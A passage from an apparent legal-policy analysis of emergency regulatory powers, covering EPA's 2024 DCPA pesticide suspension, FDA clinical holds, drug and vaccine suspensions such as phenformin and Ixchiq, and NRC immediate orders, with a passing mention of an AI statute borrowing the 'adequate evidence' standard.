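On the information available, EPA gave most weight to a comparative thyroid assay, which compares a chemical's effects on thyroid hormones in pregnant rats and their fetuses. Hormone levels in the fetuses fell at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, while the mothers showed no harmful thyroid effects at 10 milligrams. If people respond the same way, a pregnant woman could take in enough to affect her child but not her own thyroid. Earlier studies had found no harm from up to 1,000 milligrams a day on the skin, but they did not measure thyroid hormones or examine fetuses.

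EPA then worked out how much exposure it would accept. It started from 0.1 milligrams, the dose with no effect on the fetal rats. It divided by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others.

| Milligrams per kilogram a day | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | The most EPA would accept for adults, including pregnant women |
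| 0.1 | No effect on fetal rats |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Exposure implied by EPA's estimates for someone at the edge of a sprayed field |
| 1 | Thyroid hormones fall in fetal rats |
| 2.42 | Highest estimated exposure of workers who mix, load or spray DCPA |
| 10 | No harmful thyroid effects in the mothers |

EPA's highest estimate of workers' exposure to DCPA was more than twice the dose that had affected fetal rats, so its concern did not depend on safety factors. Regulators often find exposures that are above the accepted level but well below any dose that has harmed animals. However, the DCPA exposure estimates came from models and assumptions, and EPA cited general research on thyroid hormones and child development but no study of children whose mothers had worked with DCPA. EPA also said in its press release that some pregnant handlers could receive four to 20 times the safe amount, while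 the highest estimate in the order is more than 2,000 times the safe amount. EPA did not explain the difference in the release.

The harm was serious because of the hormones' role in brain development, where even a brief disturbance at a critical stage may have lifelong effects. It was also immediate because DCPA, unlike dinoseb, had no off-season. California farmers plant broccoli and related crops all year and used DCPA in every month. Under the label, workers could return to a field 12 hours after spraying, but for most tasks EPA still found a risk of concern more than 30 days later.

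EPA was least specific about probability. It called the risk to fetuses significant and noted that use under the existing label could lawfully continue, but it estimated neither the chance that an exposed child would be harmed nor the number of pregnant women exposed, so readers of the order cannot tell whether it expected ten children to be harmed or a thousand. A court would probably have accepted this, since *Love* requires only a rough balance, but even a wide range for the number of children harmed would have made the comparison with growers' losses easier to check.

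EPA's assessment of those losses shows the influence of *Love*. The agency reviewed each crop use, consulted the Department of Agriculture and used a report from the University of California, Davis. It estimated that growers of bok choy, collards and kale could lose up to 20% of gross revenue. Growers who sowed broccoli directly in the field would pay about $40 more per acre if they could hire people to weed by hand, and could lose over $700 per acre if they could not. Green onion and leek growers in California had no other registered herbicide to use before the crop emerged. EPA noted that farmers were paying $113 an acre for DCPA when alternatives cost between $4 and $90, which suggested that some could not easily replace it.

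However, relatively few farmers used DCPA. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate* puts the share of the broccoli crop treated at about 14%, and the shares of cauliflower, cabbage and dry onions at 5% or less. In its order, EPA predicted a negligible effect on consumers because world prices would hardly change. But if growers cannot raise their prices, they bear the whole loss themselves, and EPA did not calculate the total.

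### Why the maker's own halt was not enough

EPA suspended DCPA even though AMVAC had already stopped selling it, partly because growers still held stocks. The agency also could not verify or enforce the company's promise not to sell it, so AMVAC could have resumed sales at any time. Leventhal had suggested in 1972 that voluntary but enforceable agreements with manufacturers might take the place of a full suspension.

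AMVAC had also proposed stricter labels, which by May 2024 had met most of EPA's objections. A 200-foot buffer around fields would protect neighbours, and a ban on spraying over transplanted crops would protect workers who entered the fields later. The remaining objection concerned the people who handled the chemical. EPA measures their safety by dividing the no-effect dose by the exposure, and it wanted this margin to be at least 100. Spraying only in narrow bands brought it to between 32 and 41, and a limit on how much each worker could handle in a day brought it to 98.

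EPA rejected the daily limit despite that figure because inspectors would have had no reliable way to check it. Workers may mix, load, spray and clean equipment on the same day, and farms keep no record of how much each person handles. The remaining disagreement over the new label was therefore mainly about whether farms would follow it. That would have been weak grounds for an emergency if the new label had already been in force, but the stocks on farms still carried the old one. EPA might have banned use under the old label and allowed it under the new one, but only by relying on a limit it could not enforce.

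AMVAC never raised these points at a cancellation hearing. On August 19, less than two weeks after EPA announced the order, the company asked the agency to cancel its remaining registrations. EPA (2024) announced the final cancellation on October 22, 11 weeks after the order, although it had allowed at least 18 months for the process. EPA kept the ban on using existing stocks, which AMVAC was collecting from growers. AMVAC also said it would give up its registrations abroad.

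The case ended quickly, so possible weaknesses in the order went unexamined. For example, EPA required a safety margin of 100 for bystanders in one part of the order and 30 in another, without explaining the difference.

### Almost 40 years without an emergency order

In its 2024 announcements, EPA stressed how rare the order was but did not directly explain why it had issued no others since dinoseb. It did say that suspending or cancelling a pesticide takes a great deal of staff and time, partly because of FIFRA's procedures. EPA can issue an emergency order without holding a hearing first, but it must still assess risks and benefits well enough to satisfy a court, and must start a cancellation case within 90 days.

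The agency also had easier options. Crowell & Moring note that EPA has repeatedly suspended pesticides because companies failed to submit required data. In such cases it has to show only that a study is missing, not that the pesticide is a hazard. EPA can also negotiate, since a company that expects to lose a registration may prefer to surrender it on agreed terms. AMVAC gave up most of its DCPA products in 2023, before any emergency order.

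*Love v. Thomas* may also have discouraged EPA from using its emergency power. EPA lost that case, its last emergency case before DCPA, because it had studied growers' losses too hastily. For DCPA, it finished a full benefits assessment in spring 2023, more than a year before the order. If EPA believes it always needs such an assessment, it will struggle to use the power in a sudden emergency. The timing fits this explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it. The long gap between emergency orders also does not prove that EPA was too timid, since companies may have voluntarily withdrawn the worst products.

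### Eleven years from data demand to order

As early as 1999, EPA had signs that DCPA affected the thyroid in rats. In 2013 it ordered AMVAC to submit more than 20 studies, including a thyroid assay due in January 2016. The company delivered a preliminary report on doses in May 2021 and the full assay in August 2022.

DCPA stayed on the market in the meantime, and the burden of persuasion put no pressure on AMVAC because EPA had not started a case against the company. AMVAC was responsible for producing the study, so it controlled the decisive evidence and could keep selling DCPA while the study was delayed. Without the study, EPA would have struggled to show a substantial likelihood of serious harm, because the earlier tests had not measured the relevant effect.

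The missing-data suspension was meant to solve this problem, and the threat of it probably did prompt AMVAC to deliver the assay. But when EPA finally suspended the registration in August 2023 over other overdue studies, the order covered only the concentrated ingredient that AMVAC sold to manufacturers, so farmers could still buy and use the finished weedkiller. EPA lifted the suspension that November, after AMVAC supplied the data under a settlement. By then the agency had known for at least six months that the product was dangerous, but a suspension for missing data has to end when the data arrive, whatever they show.

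AMVAC caused only part of the delay. EPA took nine months to assess the risk to workers from the thyroid assay, and another fifteen to issue the emergency order, while it considered a series of proposed labels. A challenger could fairly have asked why a danger that EPA had tolerated for two years had become an emergency. Legally, earlier delay does not make the hazard less imminent, because the test concerns the harm expected over the next few months. But if the evidence justified an emergency order in August 2024, most of it would also have justified one in May 2023.

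A legislature could reduce the first delay by automatically suspending sales of every product that contains an ingredient once a required safety study of that ingredient is a fixed time overdue. The manufacturer would then lose money by waiting. Such a rule would sometimes remove a safe product because of late paperwork, and farmers who had no part in the delay would share the cost, so it would be best limited to studies of a specific suspected danger, such as the thyroid assay. With a year's grace, the rule would have stopped sales of DCPA in January 2017.

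## Drugs and medical devices: clinical holds, withdrawals and recalls

AMVAC could keep selling DCPA for years while EPA waited for the company's thyroid study. A company that wants to test a new drug on people gains nothing from such a delay, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may stop a trial if it has too little information to judge the risk. But the government normally needs evidence that a drug, vaccine or medical device already on sale is dangerous before it can halt sales immediately.

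| Power | Required finding | When the company can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold on a trial | An unreasonable and significant risk, or too little information to assess the risk, among other grounds | Usually in informal talks beforehand; the rule provides no hearing |
| Immediate termination of a trial | An immediate and substantial danger to people's health | At a hearing afterwards |
| Suspension of a licence for a vaccine or other biologic (a product made from living material) | Reasonable grounds to believe that a ground for revoking the licence exists and creates a danger to health | Afterwards; the suspension rule does not itself provide a hearing |
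| Suspension of a drug's approval | An imminent hazard to public health | At an expedited hearing afterwards |
| Order to stop distributing a device | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | In a consultation beforehand |

The threshold formula explains part of the difference between trials and products on sale. When a drug is suspended, each user of an approved drug loses a demonstrated benefit, whereas a trial participant loses a treatment that may not work. Suspending an approved drug therefore does more harm relative to the harm of leaving it in use, which raises the threshold. Approved drugs also have more users than experimental ones, but this matters less because it increases both harms.

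### Grounds for a clinical hold

The sponsor of a trial, usually a drug company, must first send FDA an investigational new drug application, which describes the drug, the earlier tests and the planned trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless FDA objects.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) lists five grounds for a hold on a Phase 1 trial, which is usually the first and smallest test in people. Three are "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" to participants, unqualified doctors running the trial, and a brochure that gives those doctors misleading, wrong or materially incomplete information about the drug. FDA may also stop a trial if the application lacks enough information to assess the risks, or if a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might affect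 their fertility or offspring.

The same grounds apply to Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, which test the drug on larger groups. FDA may also stop these trials if their design is "clearly deficient" for their stated purpose. Before FDA issued the final rules in 1987, one commenter wanted this ground for Phase 1 too, since a badly designed trial might not be safe. Others thought FDA should never stop a trial just because it disliked the science. FDA explained in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that it would leave Phase 1 design to sponsors so as not to hinder early innovation. In later phases, a design that cannot achieve the trial's purpose exposes people to risk for nothing. The word "clearly" was meant to put a substantial burden on FDA, so that it would not hold up a trial over trivial flaws.

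The information ground is unusual among emergency powers because FDA does not have to show, or even suspect, that the drug is dangerous. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples. A sponsor may have described a product's impurities too vaguely for anyone to tell whether they are a health hazard, or its animal studies may not support the dose and duration planned for people. In such cases, an official cannot judge whether the probability of harm exceeds the threshold. The rule makes the trial wait, which gives the sponsor a strong reason to produce the data quickly.

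The regulation limits this power to information that another rule already requires in every application. This helps prevent officials from continually asking for more, although they still have to judge how much is sufficient. Using the power can also harm future patients by delaying a trial of an effective drug. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify those patients.

*Responding to a Clinical Hold*, a guide from the National Institutes of Health, cites FDA research that found product quality to be the most common reason for holds, followed by clinical and toxicology concerns. If impurities and manufacturing problems cause the most holds, many holds probably begin before any participant is harmed. The guide does not give the share of trials that FDA puts on hold.

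### From telephone call to resumption

FDA must try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before it imposes a hold, unless participants face an immediate and serious risk. The official in charge of the review can give the order by telephone, naming the trials it covers and briefly explaining why, but must send a written explanation within 30 days. No new participants may receive the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

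To resume a trial on hold, the sponsor sends FDA a "complete response" that addresses every deficiency in the order. FDA then has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it will not. If FDA misses the deadline, the trial stays on hold, whereas a new trial may start if FDA has not responded within 30 days.

Several commenters objected to this procedure before FDA made it final in 1987. One asked for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and longer notice of other holds. Another proposed that holds unrelated to participants' safety and rights should wait until the sponsor had used up its appeals. FDA refused because its reviewers had only 30 days before a new trial could begin, and sponsors could substantially change an ongoing trial without telling FDA in advance. This is a good reason for speed when participants may be in danger, but it is less persuasive for a design flaw in a trial that has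 been running for months, where a few days' notice would rarely hurt anyone. A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask FDA to reconsider. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, FDA may declare the application inactive.

A hold can also be partial, covering one trial out of several, one part of a trial or a single hospital. One commenter on the proposed rules worried that FDA would halt a study with six investigators because one was unqualified. The agency replied that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's work. Partial holds are attractive under the threshold formula because they reduce the harm the order itself causes while still protecting people where the danger lies.

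FDA's *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004) gives the clearest account of how much evidence a hold requires. It concerns doctors who, for instance, falsify safety data or enrol patients whose other conditions make the drug especially risky for them. Disqualifying such a doctor includes an opportunity for a hearing and generally takes many months or years, but FDA can put the doctor's trials on hold in the meantime. It considers how serious the violation is and how certain the misconduct is, though credible preliminary evidence that suggests a substantial risk may be enough. That evidence might be a report from the trial's sponsor or ethics board before FDA has inspected anything. Poor record-keeping would seldom justify a hold. A hold relates to disqualification much as suspending a government contractor relates to debarring one.

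### Ending a trial immediately

FDA can also terminate an application, which ends every trial under it and requires the sponsor to recall or dispose of unused supplies of the drug. Under the eCFR's *Termination*, the agency normally proposes termination in writing and gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem or explain. If FDA does not accept the explanation, the sponsor can ask for a hearing before the decision.

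FDA skips these steps if it concludes that continuing presents "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals". The director of its drug or biologics centre must then terminate the application immediately, and the sponsor may have a hearing afterwards on whether to reinstate it. The proposed rule had referred to a significant danger to public health, but FDA changed the wording to focus on individuals, which suits trials that may have only a few dozen participants.

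A clinical hold stops a trial as quickly as immediate termination and requires less proof, so FDA seldom needs termination to protect participants. Under the regulation, FDA should try informal talks or a hold first in most cases. Sponsors have more protection against termination, even though it is the more drastic order. They can have a hearing if FDA terminates a trial, but can only ask for reconsideration of a hold, even one that lasts for years. A legislature that copies the clinical hold might give the sponsor a hearing once a hold has lasted a fixed time.

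### Approved drugs and the imminent-hazard power

FDA must ordinarily offer a manufacturer a hearing before it withdraws approval of a drug. A case about DES, a carcinogenic growth hormone that farmers implanted in livestock, showed that FDA cannot avoid the hearing just by pointing to missing information. After inspectors found traces of DES in edible parts of slaughtered animals, FDA withdrew its approval of the implants and tried to make the manufacturer prove they were safe in order to get a hearing. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), the court rejected this because FDA had not adequately investigated what the traces meant for safety or weighed the risks against the benefits for meat production. The manufacturer could keep selling the implants while FDA reconsidered.

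The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as later amended, allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes FDA, to suspend an approval immediately if there is "an imminent hazard to the public health". The Secretary may not delegate this power. The eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* requires FDA to offer an expedited hearing promptly after the suspension.

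Section 2.5 of the eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* defines an imminent hazard for FDA. The evidence must be "sufficient to show" that a product poses a significant threat to health, that the situation needs immediate correction to prevent injury, and that it should not continue during a hearing. The final injury need not have occurred. The FDA Commissioner considers the expected number of injuries and their nature, severity and duration. The expected number reflects probability because it depends on how many people use the product and how likely each is to be hurt. The definition does not specify how convincing "sufficient" evidence must be, or mention what patients would lose if the product were suspended.

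### Phenformin

In July 1977, Joseph Califano became the first Secretary to use the power, against phenformin, a pill for adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. The drug lowered their blood sugar with fewer restrictions on diet and let them put off insulin treatment. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it.

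In October 1976, FDA's outside advisers unanimously recommended removing phenformin from the market. The following April, the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the Secretary to suspend it. FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings in May and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. The agency's Bureau of Drugs then used manufacturers' information, foreign research and hospital records to estimate the drug's danger.

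| Estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of lactic acidosis per 1,000 users a year | 0.25 | 4 |
| Deaths per 1,000 users a year | 0.125 | 2 |
| Deaths a month | 4 | 60 |
| Deaths during the 6 to 12 months that withdrawal might take | 10 | 700 |

The monthly figures imply somewhat under 400,000 users. The highest death rate is 16 times the lowest, and the bottom row is slightly inconsistent with the one above it, because four deaths a month would make 24 in six months. Still, unlike EPA's DCPA order, the estimates let a critic ask whether even the lowest figure would justify the suspension. The Bureau also calculated that phenformin's death rate was 5 to 80 times that of other widely used drugs known to kill some patients even when doctors prescribed them properly.

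Califano weighed five considerations: (1) how severe the harm would be during the withdrawal proceedings, (2) how likely that harm was, (3) what risks patients would face if they suddenly lost the drug, (4) how likely the proceedings were to end in withdrawal, and (5) whether a less drastic measure would protect people. The third fills the gap in FDA's definition. The fourth is not among the pesticide factors and resembles the likelihood-of-success test for a preliminary injunction. It guards against suspending a drug that will probably return to the market a few months later.

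In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), seven doctors and six of their patients sued to block the suspension. Judge Corcoran refused in his *Memorandum and Order*. He asked only whether Califano had acted arbitrarily and did not decide which side was right on the medical question. The plaintiffs argued that an imminent hazard meant a crisis, but Corcoran applied the test used for pesticides, a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the proceedings. When they objected that much of the data was old, he answered that FDA had worked out the size of the risk only after re-examining the data that summer. He also accepted Califano's view that the stronger warnings manufacturers had added to the label in January would not reduce use quickly enough.

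Califano's order gave the manufacturers 90 days to end general sales, until October 23, so that patients could change treatment safely. The Bureau estimated that 12 to 180 people would die in that time if use did not fall. The ordinary hearing was due to start on October 5, before the ban took full effect, though a final decision would have taken months longer. The plaintiffs argued that the statute did not allow a delayed suspension. Corcoran thought Congress could not have meant the power to be all or nothing, and he also approved a plan to keep supplying the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. The delay was defensible because making diabetics stop a drug overnight has its own dangers. But a regulator who allows a delay needs to explain why a danger too urgent for a hearing still leaves time for a gradual withdrawal.

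### Recall classes and compulsory device recalls

In the eCFR's *General Provisions*, a recall is a company's own removal or correction of a product that FDA considers unlawful and would otherwise take legal action against. A correction can be a repair or a new label, so the product may stay where it is. FDA then rates the danger by assigning the recall a class, though news reports often describe a "Class I recall" as if FDA had ordered it.

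| Class | Danger from the product |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Possible temporary or medically reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, the grade follows an assessment of the hazard's seriousness, likelihood and consequences. It helps hospitals and the public judge how urgently to respond, but it does not require the company to do anything.

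Congress gave FDA a separate power to compel recalls of medical devices in 1990, after a House committee complained that FDA could order the recall of a defective device only by showing that it had fallen short of the state of the art when it was designed and made. A pacemaker could meet that standard and still prove deadly. The Federal Register (1994) explains that the new power depends only on the danger a device poses. If FDA finds "a reasonable probability" that a device would cause serious harm or death, it may order the company to stop distributing it immediately and to alert health professionals and the facilities that use it. The Code of Federal Regulations requires FDA to give the company a chance to consult first. FDA describes compulsory recalls as rare because manufacturers usually act voluntarily.

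The test for issuing a compulsory order is worded almost identically to the definition of a Class I recall. That wording specifies how likely harm must be, whereas the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" in the rule for suspending a vaccine sets the standard of proof.

FDA often asks a company to halt sales before it considers an order. In 2021 it recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's covid vaccine and did not need an order. In July 2025, after three deaths that might have been connected with Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapies, FDA put the company's trials of experimental therapies for one group of muscle diseases on hold. It only asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, an approved gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

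Sarepta at first refused to stop supplying patients who could still walk. Global Genes, a news service on rare diseases, quotes its explanation that the data showed "no new or changed safety signals" in that group. Within days Sarepta announced a temporary pause in all US shipments, in a letter of July 21 published by PPMD (2025), a patients' organisation. In November FDA made the same distinction that Sarepta had made in July. After investigating two deaths from liver failure among boys who could not walk, it limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added a prominent warning about liver damage, according to AABB's *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy* (2025).

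### The suspension of the vaccine Ixchiq

A month after its request to Sarepta, FDA asked the French company Valneva to stop distributing Ixchiq, a vaccine against chikungunya. The mosquito-borne virus causes fever and joint pain that can last for years. Valneva did not agree, and FDA suspended the vaccine's licence the next day, August 22, 2025.

FDA had approved the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq in 2023 because it produced antibodies that were reasonably likely to protect people, but no trial had yet shown that it prevented the disease. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can cause a chikungunya-like illness. In May 2025, after reports of serious illness in older people, FDA recommended a pause for everyone aged 60 or over. On August 6 it replaced the pause with stronger warnings and advised most US travellers against the vaccine. The suspension came 16 days later.

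The letter from FDA (2025) relied on the rule for biologics, under which the agency needed "reasonable grounds to believe" that Ixchiq was not safe for all its intended uses and was therefore a danger to health. This standard is close to adequate evidence. The rule does not require an imminent hazard or a decision by the Secretary, so it is easier to suspend a vaccine than a pill like phenformin. Vinayak Prasad, the director of FDA's biologics centre, signed the Ixchiq order himself. The lower standard was somewhat justified in this case because the vaccine's benefit was still nearly as uncertain as that of a drug in a trial.

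The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) points out that, without a suspension, a product can stay on sale throughout withdrawal proceedings. The firm adds that FDA's earlier proposals to withdraw products had not come with a suspension. Phenformin was an exception, though the Secretary rather than FDA suspended it.

Prasad's memorandum explaining the decision, *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*, lists 32 people with serious adverse events, including 21 who were hospitalised and three who died. Tests had found the vaccine strain of the virus in five of them, including an 84-year-old man who died of brain inflammation, so the vaccine almost certainly caused those illnesses. Only four of the reports were newer than the data behind the August 6 decision. Three concerned people aged 70 to 82. The fourth concerned a 55-year-old man with high blood pressure, who was recovering from symptoms that suggested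 inflammation of the brain or its lining. He was the seventh person under 65 with a serious report and the sixth whose symptoms resembled chikungunya. Prasad concluded that the reaction could occur in adults of any age covered by the licence, including relatively healthy ones.

Valneva (2025) replied that all four cases resembled ones already known from trials and earlier use, particularly among the elderly people whom the label warned about. This does not show that the vaccine was safe enough, since a known danger can still be too great, but it does raise the question of why FDA changed its mind in 16 days. A seventh case after six similar ones adds little evidence, and FDA's analysis of benefits and risks dated from July, before the new label. George Tidmarsh was acting director of the centre when staff briefed him on August 4, but Prasad was director by the time of the suspension. A different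 judgement of much the same evidence may explain the suspension as much as the four reports do.

The July analysis was based on a hypothetical 100,000 travellers in each age group visiting an area with an outbreak as severe as the one on the French island of La Réunion in 2025. The last column below shows the rate calculated from the serious reports and the estimated number of doses given.

| Age | Hospital stays prevented, trip of up to 4 weeks | Hospital stays prevented, 6-month trip | Serious adverse events in FDA's analysis | Serious adverse events implied by reports |
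|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 7 | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 and over | 37 | 220 | 250 | 136 |

On FDA's figures, the vaccine did more harm than good in every scenario. On the reported figures, it did more harm than good for short trips but more good than harm for six-month stays. Prasad presented both sets of numbers without reconciling them. He noted that doctors and patients usually report too few cases, and if they had missed half of those among younger adults, the advantage would disappear. The analysis also favored the vaccine by assuming it was 97% effective. But it compared hospital stays with serious adverse events, not all of which put people in hospital. The case against vaccination was therefore strong for ordinary tourists but weaker for people spending months in a severe outbreak, who could still receive the vaccine under the August 6 label. CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for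 chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns* reports that the European Medicines Agency had lifted its own restriction on older people in July.

No hearing examined these figures. In November, Valneva (2025) said it had answered FDA and was waiting to hear more. In January, FDA put the vaccine's investigational application on clinical hold because of one new case abroad, in a younger adult who had received three vaccines at once. Valneva (2026) called a link with Ixchiq plausible but undetermined, and no trial was vaccinating anyone at the time. The company gave up the application and the US licence but continued to market the vaccine elsewhere.

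FDA revoked Ixchiq's licence on January 29. Its letter, *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026), also released Valneva from the studies it had been required to carry out. One was a randomised trial with at least 10,000 vaccinated people, which would have measured how well Ixchiq works and how often it causes severe illness. Valneva says it still intends to carry out its planned studies, subject to talks with regulators, but US law no longer requires it to.

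## Nuclear plants: shutdown on adequate evidence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs about as much proof to shut down a reactor immediately as FDA needed to suspend Ixchiq. NRC has defined this standard, called "adequate evidence," in some detail and has given licensees a quick way to contest an order.

### Grounds for an immediate order

An NRC order ordinarily takes effect only after the licensee has had a chance to contest it. Under the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, an order must state either the violations NRC alleges or the "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that justify the action, so NRC can act against a plant that has broken no rule.

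NRC can make an order take effect immediately if the public's health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation is wilful. These two grounds match exceptions in the Administrative Procedure Act, which otherwise entitles a licensee to a warning and a chance to comply before it loses a licence. NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) dates the agency's use of immediate orders to 1962. It also explains that wilfulness matters so much because NRC depends on licensees and their employees to act with integrity and report candidly. NRC can therefore act at once against a manager who knowingly falsifies a record.

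The safety ground is vague. NRC must believe that immediate action is necessary, and it has specified how convincing the evidence must be. But the rule sets no minimum probability of an accident, like the 5% in the cable-car law, no period over which to measure that probability, and no minimum severity.

### Where the standard came from

The NRC borrowed the "adequate evidence" standard from government purchasing. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the case of a contractor that the Defense Department had suspended from bidding over suspected misconduct. The department's purchasing rules already required "adequate evidence" for a suspension. The court compared this standard to probable cause and required more than uncorroborated suspicion or accusation.

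The court also limited how long the government could rely on so little evidence. After about a month, the government normally had to tell the contractor at least some of the charges and let the contractor answer them. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which later governed most federal purchasing, officials were to consider how much information they had, how credible it was, whether anything corroborated the important allegations, and what they could reasonably infer. The regulation also limited suspensions to 18 months unless legal proceedings had begun.

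NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), which proposed the standard for nuclear cases, cites *Horne Brothers* as a precedent. Under its definition, the agency's staff have adequate evidence if they hold "reasonably trustworthy information" that would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe that the charges are true or that the action is necessary for safety. A sworn statement from an informed NRC official can be enough, even if the official saw nothing first-hand. NRC stressed that this was not a preponderance test and that nobody would balance the staff's evidence against the licensee's. Under the proposal, the presiding officer would also draw every inference in the staff's favour, but the rule itself does not include this instruction.

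NRC argued that courts had accepted the standard for contractors because the government's interest was significant and the risk of wrongly harming someone was slight. The comparison is weak partly because probable cause usually concerns whether somebody did something, whereas a decision to close a reactor may depend on a prediction. NRC also adopted the low standard without the time limit on contractor suspensions. An immediate order stays in force until NRC changes it, and although the full hearing must be "expeditious", the presiding officer can postpone it for good cause, such as a criminal investigation. A legislature that uses the "adequate evidence" standard again, as in the FRONTIER Act on AI, should consider adopting the time limit too.

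### Contesting an order

A licensee can demand a full hearing on whether the order was right. It can separately ask the presiding officer, usually a board of three judges, to lift the order's immediate effect in the meantime. The table shows the timetable for that request alongside the dates in a 2020 case brought by Joseph Shea, an executive at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company.

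| Step | Time allowed | Shea's case |
|---|---|---|
| NRC issues the order | Takes effect at once | August 24 |
| The recipient answers under oath and asks the board to lift the immediate effect | 20 days, unless NRC allows more | September 22 |
| NRC staff respond | 5 days after receiving the request | September 28 |
| The board rules | "Expeditiously"; NRC expected about 15 days | November 3 |
| The Commission reviews any ruling against the order | No limit | Order still in force |

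The recipient must give specific reasons why the evidence is inadequate and attach sworn statements or other evidence. The board can hear witnesses if that would help, but neither side can demand documents or compel anyone to testify. If the board finds adequate evidence, it must uphold the immediate effect, and its ruling is NRC's final decision on that point. If it finds the evidence inadequate, the order still binds, and the plant can remain shut down, until the five-member Commission that heads the agency decides. The board can't suspend the order at any stage.

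NRC clarified the burdens of proof in 2015 because of a case in which nobody had contested the order's immediate effect. In 2006 it had barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from nuclear work for five years. One of the judges who later heard the case pointed out that the rule could be read as requiring the target of an order to prove that the order lacked adequate evidence, with only 20 days to prepare. The 2015 rule makes clear that NRC staff must persuade the board that the evidence is adequate. NRC had said the same in 1990, but only in explaining its proposed rule, so the doubt remained until the rule itself changed.

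The NRC also quoted a two-part test from a 2005 case, *Safety Light*. Staff must have adequate evidence that the licensee violated a requirement, and that the violation was wilful or poses a risk requiring immediate action. The test suits misconduct cases but fits poorly where a plant has become dangerous without anyone breaking a rule, a situation § 2.202 also covers.

### How Shea won before the board

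The NRC had banned Shea from licensed nuclear work for five years. Its staff alleged that he had dismissed a manager partly because she had complained that employees were afraid to raise concerns, and that he knew this was unlawful. In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Granting Motion to Set Aside the Immediate Effectiveness)* (2020), two of the three judges found the evidence inadequate.

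The majority accepted that adequate evidence "is not an onerous burden", but required some evidence for every element of the charge, including what Shea knew. TVA's lawyers and an internal review board had concluded that Shea could dismiss the manager for other reasons. NRC staff called this advice a cover and said they would prove this at the full hearing. The majority replied that staff could not rely on evidence they had not yet produced.

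Judge Froehlich dissented. NRC staff had filed sworn statements from two investigators and a report that drew on interviews with more than 20 people. He thought staff did not need to prove Shea's state of mind at this stage, and that the other judges had weighed TVA's documents too early. The majority had said it would not weigh the evidence and would therefore take those documents at face value. But accepting one side's documents is a way of weighing them, and on that point Froehlich's view is closer to NRC's 1990 definition. The majority had a stronger case for refusing to count evidence that had only been promised.

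The outcome depended more on the charge than on the standard of proof. The staff had chosen a charge that required actual knowledge, which is hard to prove even under a low standard. A regulator who acts because a machine is unsafe doesn't have to prove what anyone knew. The judges also did not decide whether the order was urgent enough to take effect before a hearing, although NRC had finished its investigation in January and did not issue the order until August.

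### Limits that close a reactor without an order

NRC usually does not need an order to shut down a reactor. Each operating licence includes technical specifications, which under section 50.36 of NRC's rules set limits on how the plant may run. Some are safety limits on quantities such as pressure. If the reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it without NRC's permission. Others are limiting conditions for operation, such as the minimum number of working emergency pumps. If the plant fails to meet one, the operator must shut down the reactor or take the remedial steps the specifications allow.

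The NRC's model specifications for one common type of reactor, for example, allow one gallon a minute of cooling water to leak from an unknown source. If the leak is larger, the operator has four hours to reduce it. If that fails, the operator must stop the nuclear reaction within the next six hours and have the reactor cold within 36.

Nobody has to show that a leak of 1.2 gallons a minute is likely to cause an accident. NRC and the company settled that question when they agreed on the limit, while they had time to study it and no reactor was standing idle. When a leak occurs, the operator only has to read an instrument. A fixed limit will sometimes shut down a safe plant. NRC can briefly choose not to enforce a limit if an abrupt shutdown would be riskier than continuing to operate, but a company that thinks a limit is too strict must apply to change its licence and comply in the meantime.

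Such limits work only for dangers that someone foresaw and could measure. They also depend on correct calculations and on operators who watch the instruments. The NRC's best-known immediate shutdowns came when one of these failed.

### Five plants and an error in arithmetic

On March 13, 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had designed the pipes at all five with a computer program that could underestimate the force of an earthquake. The error was discovered after engineers rechecked pipes at Beaver Valley and calculated higher stresses.

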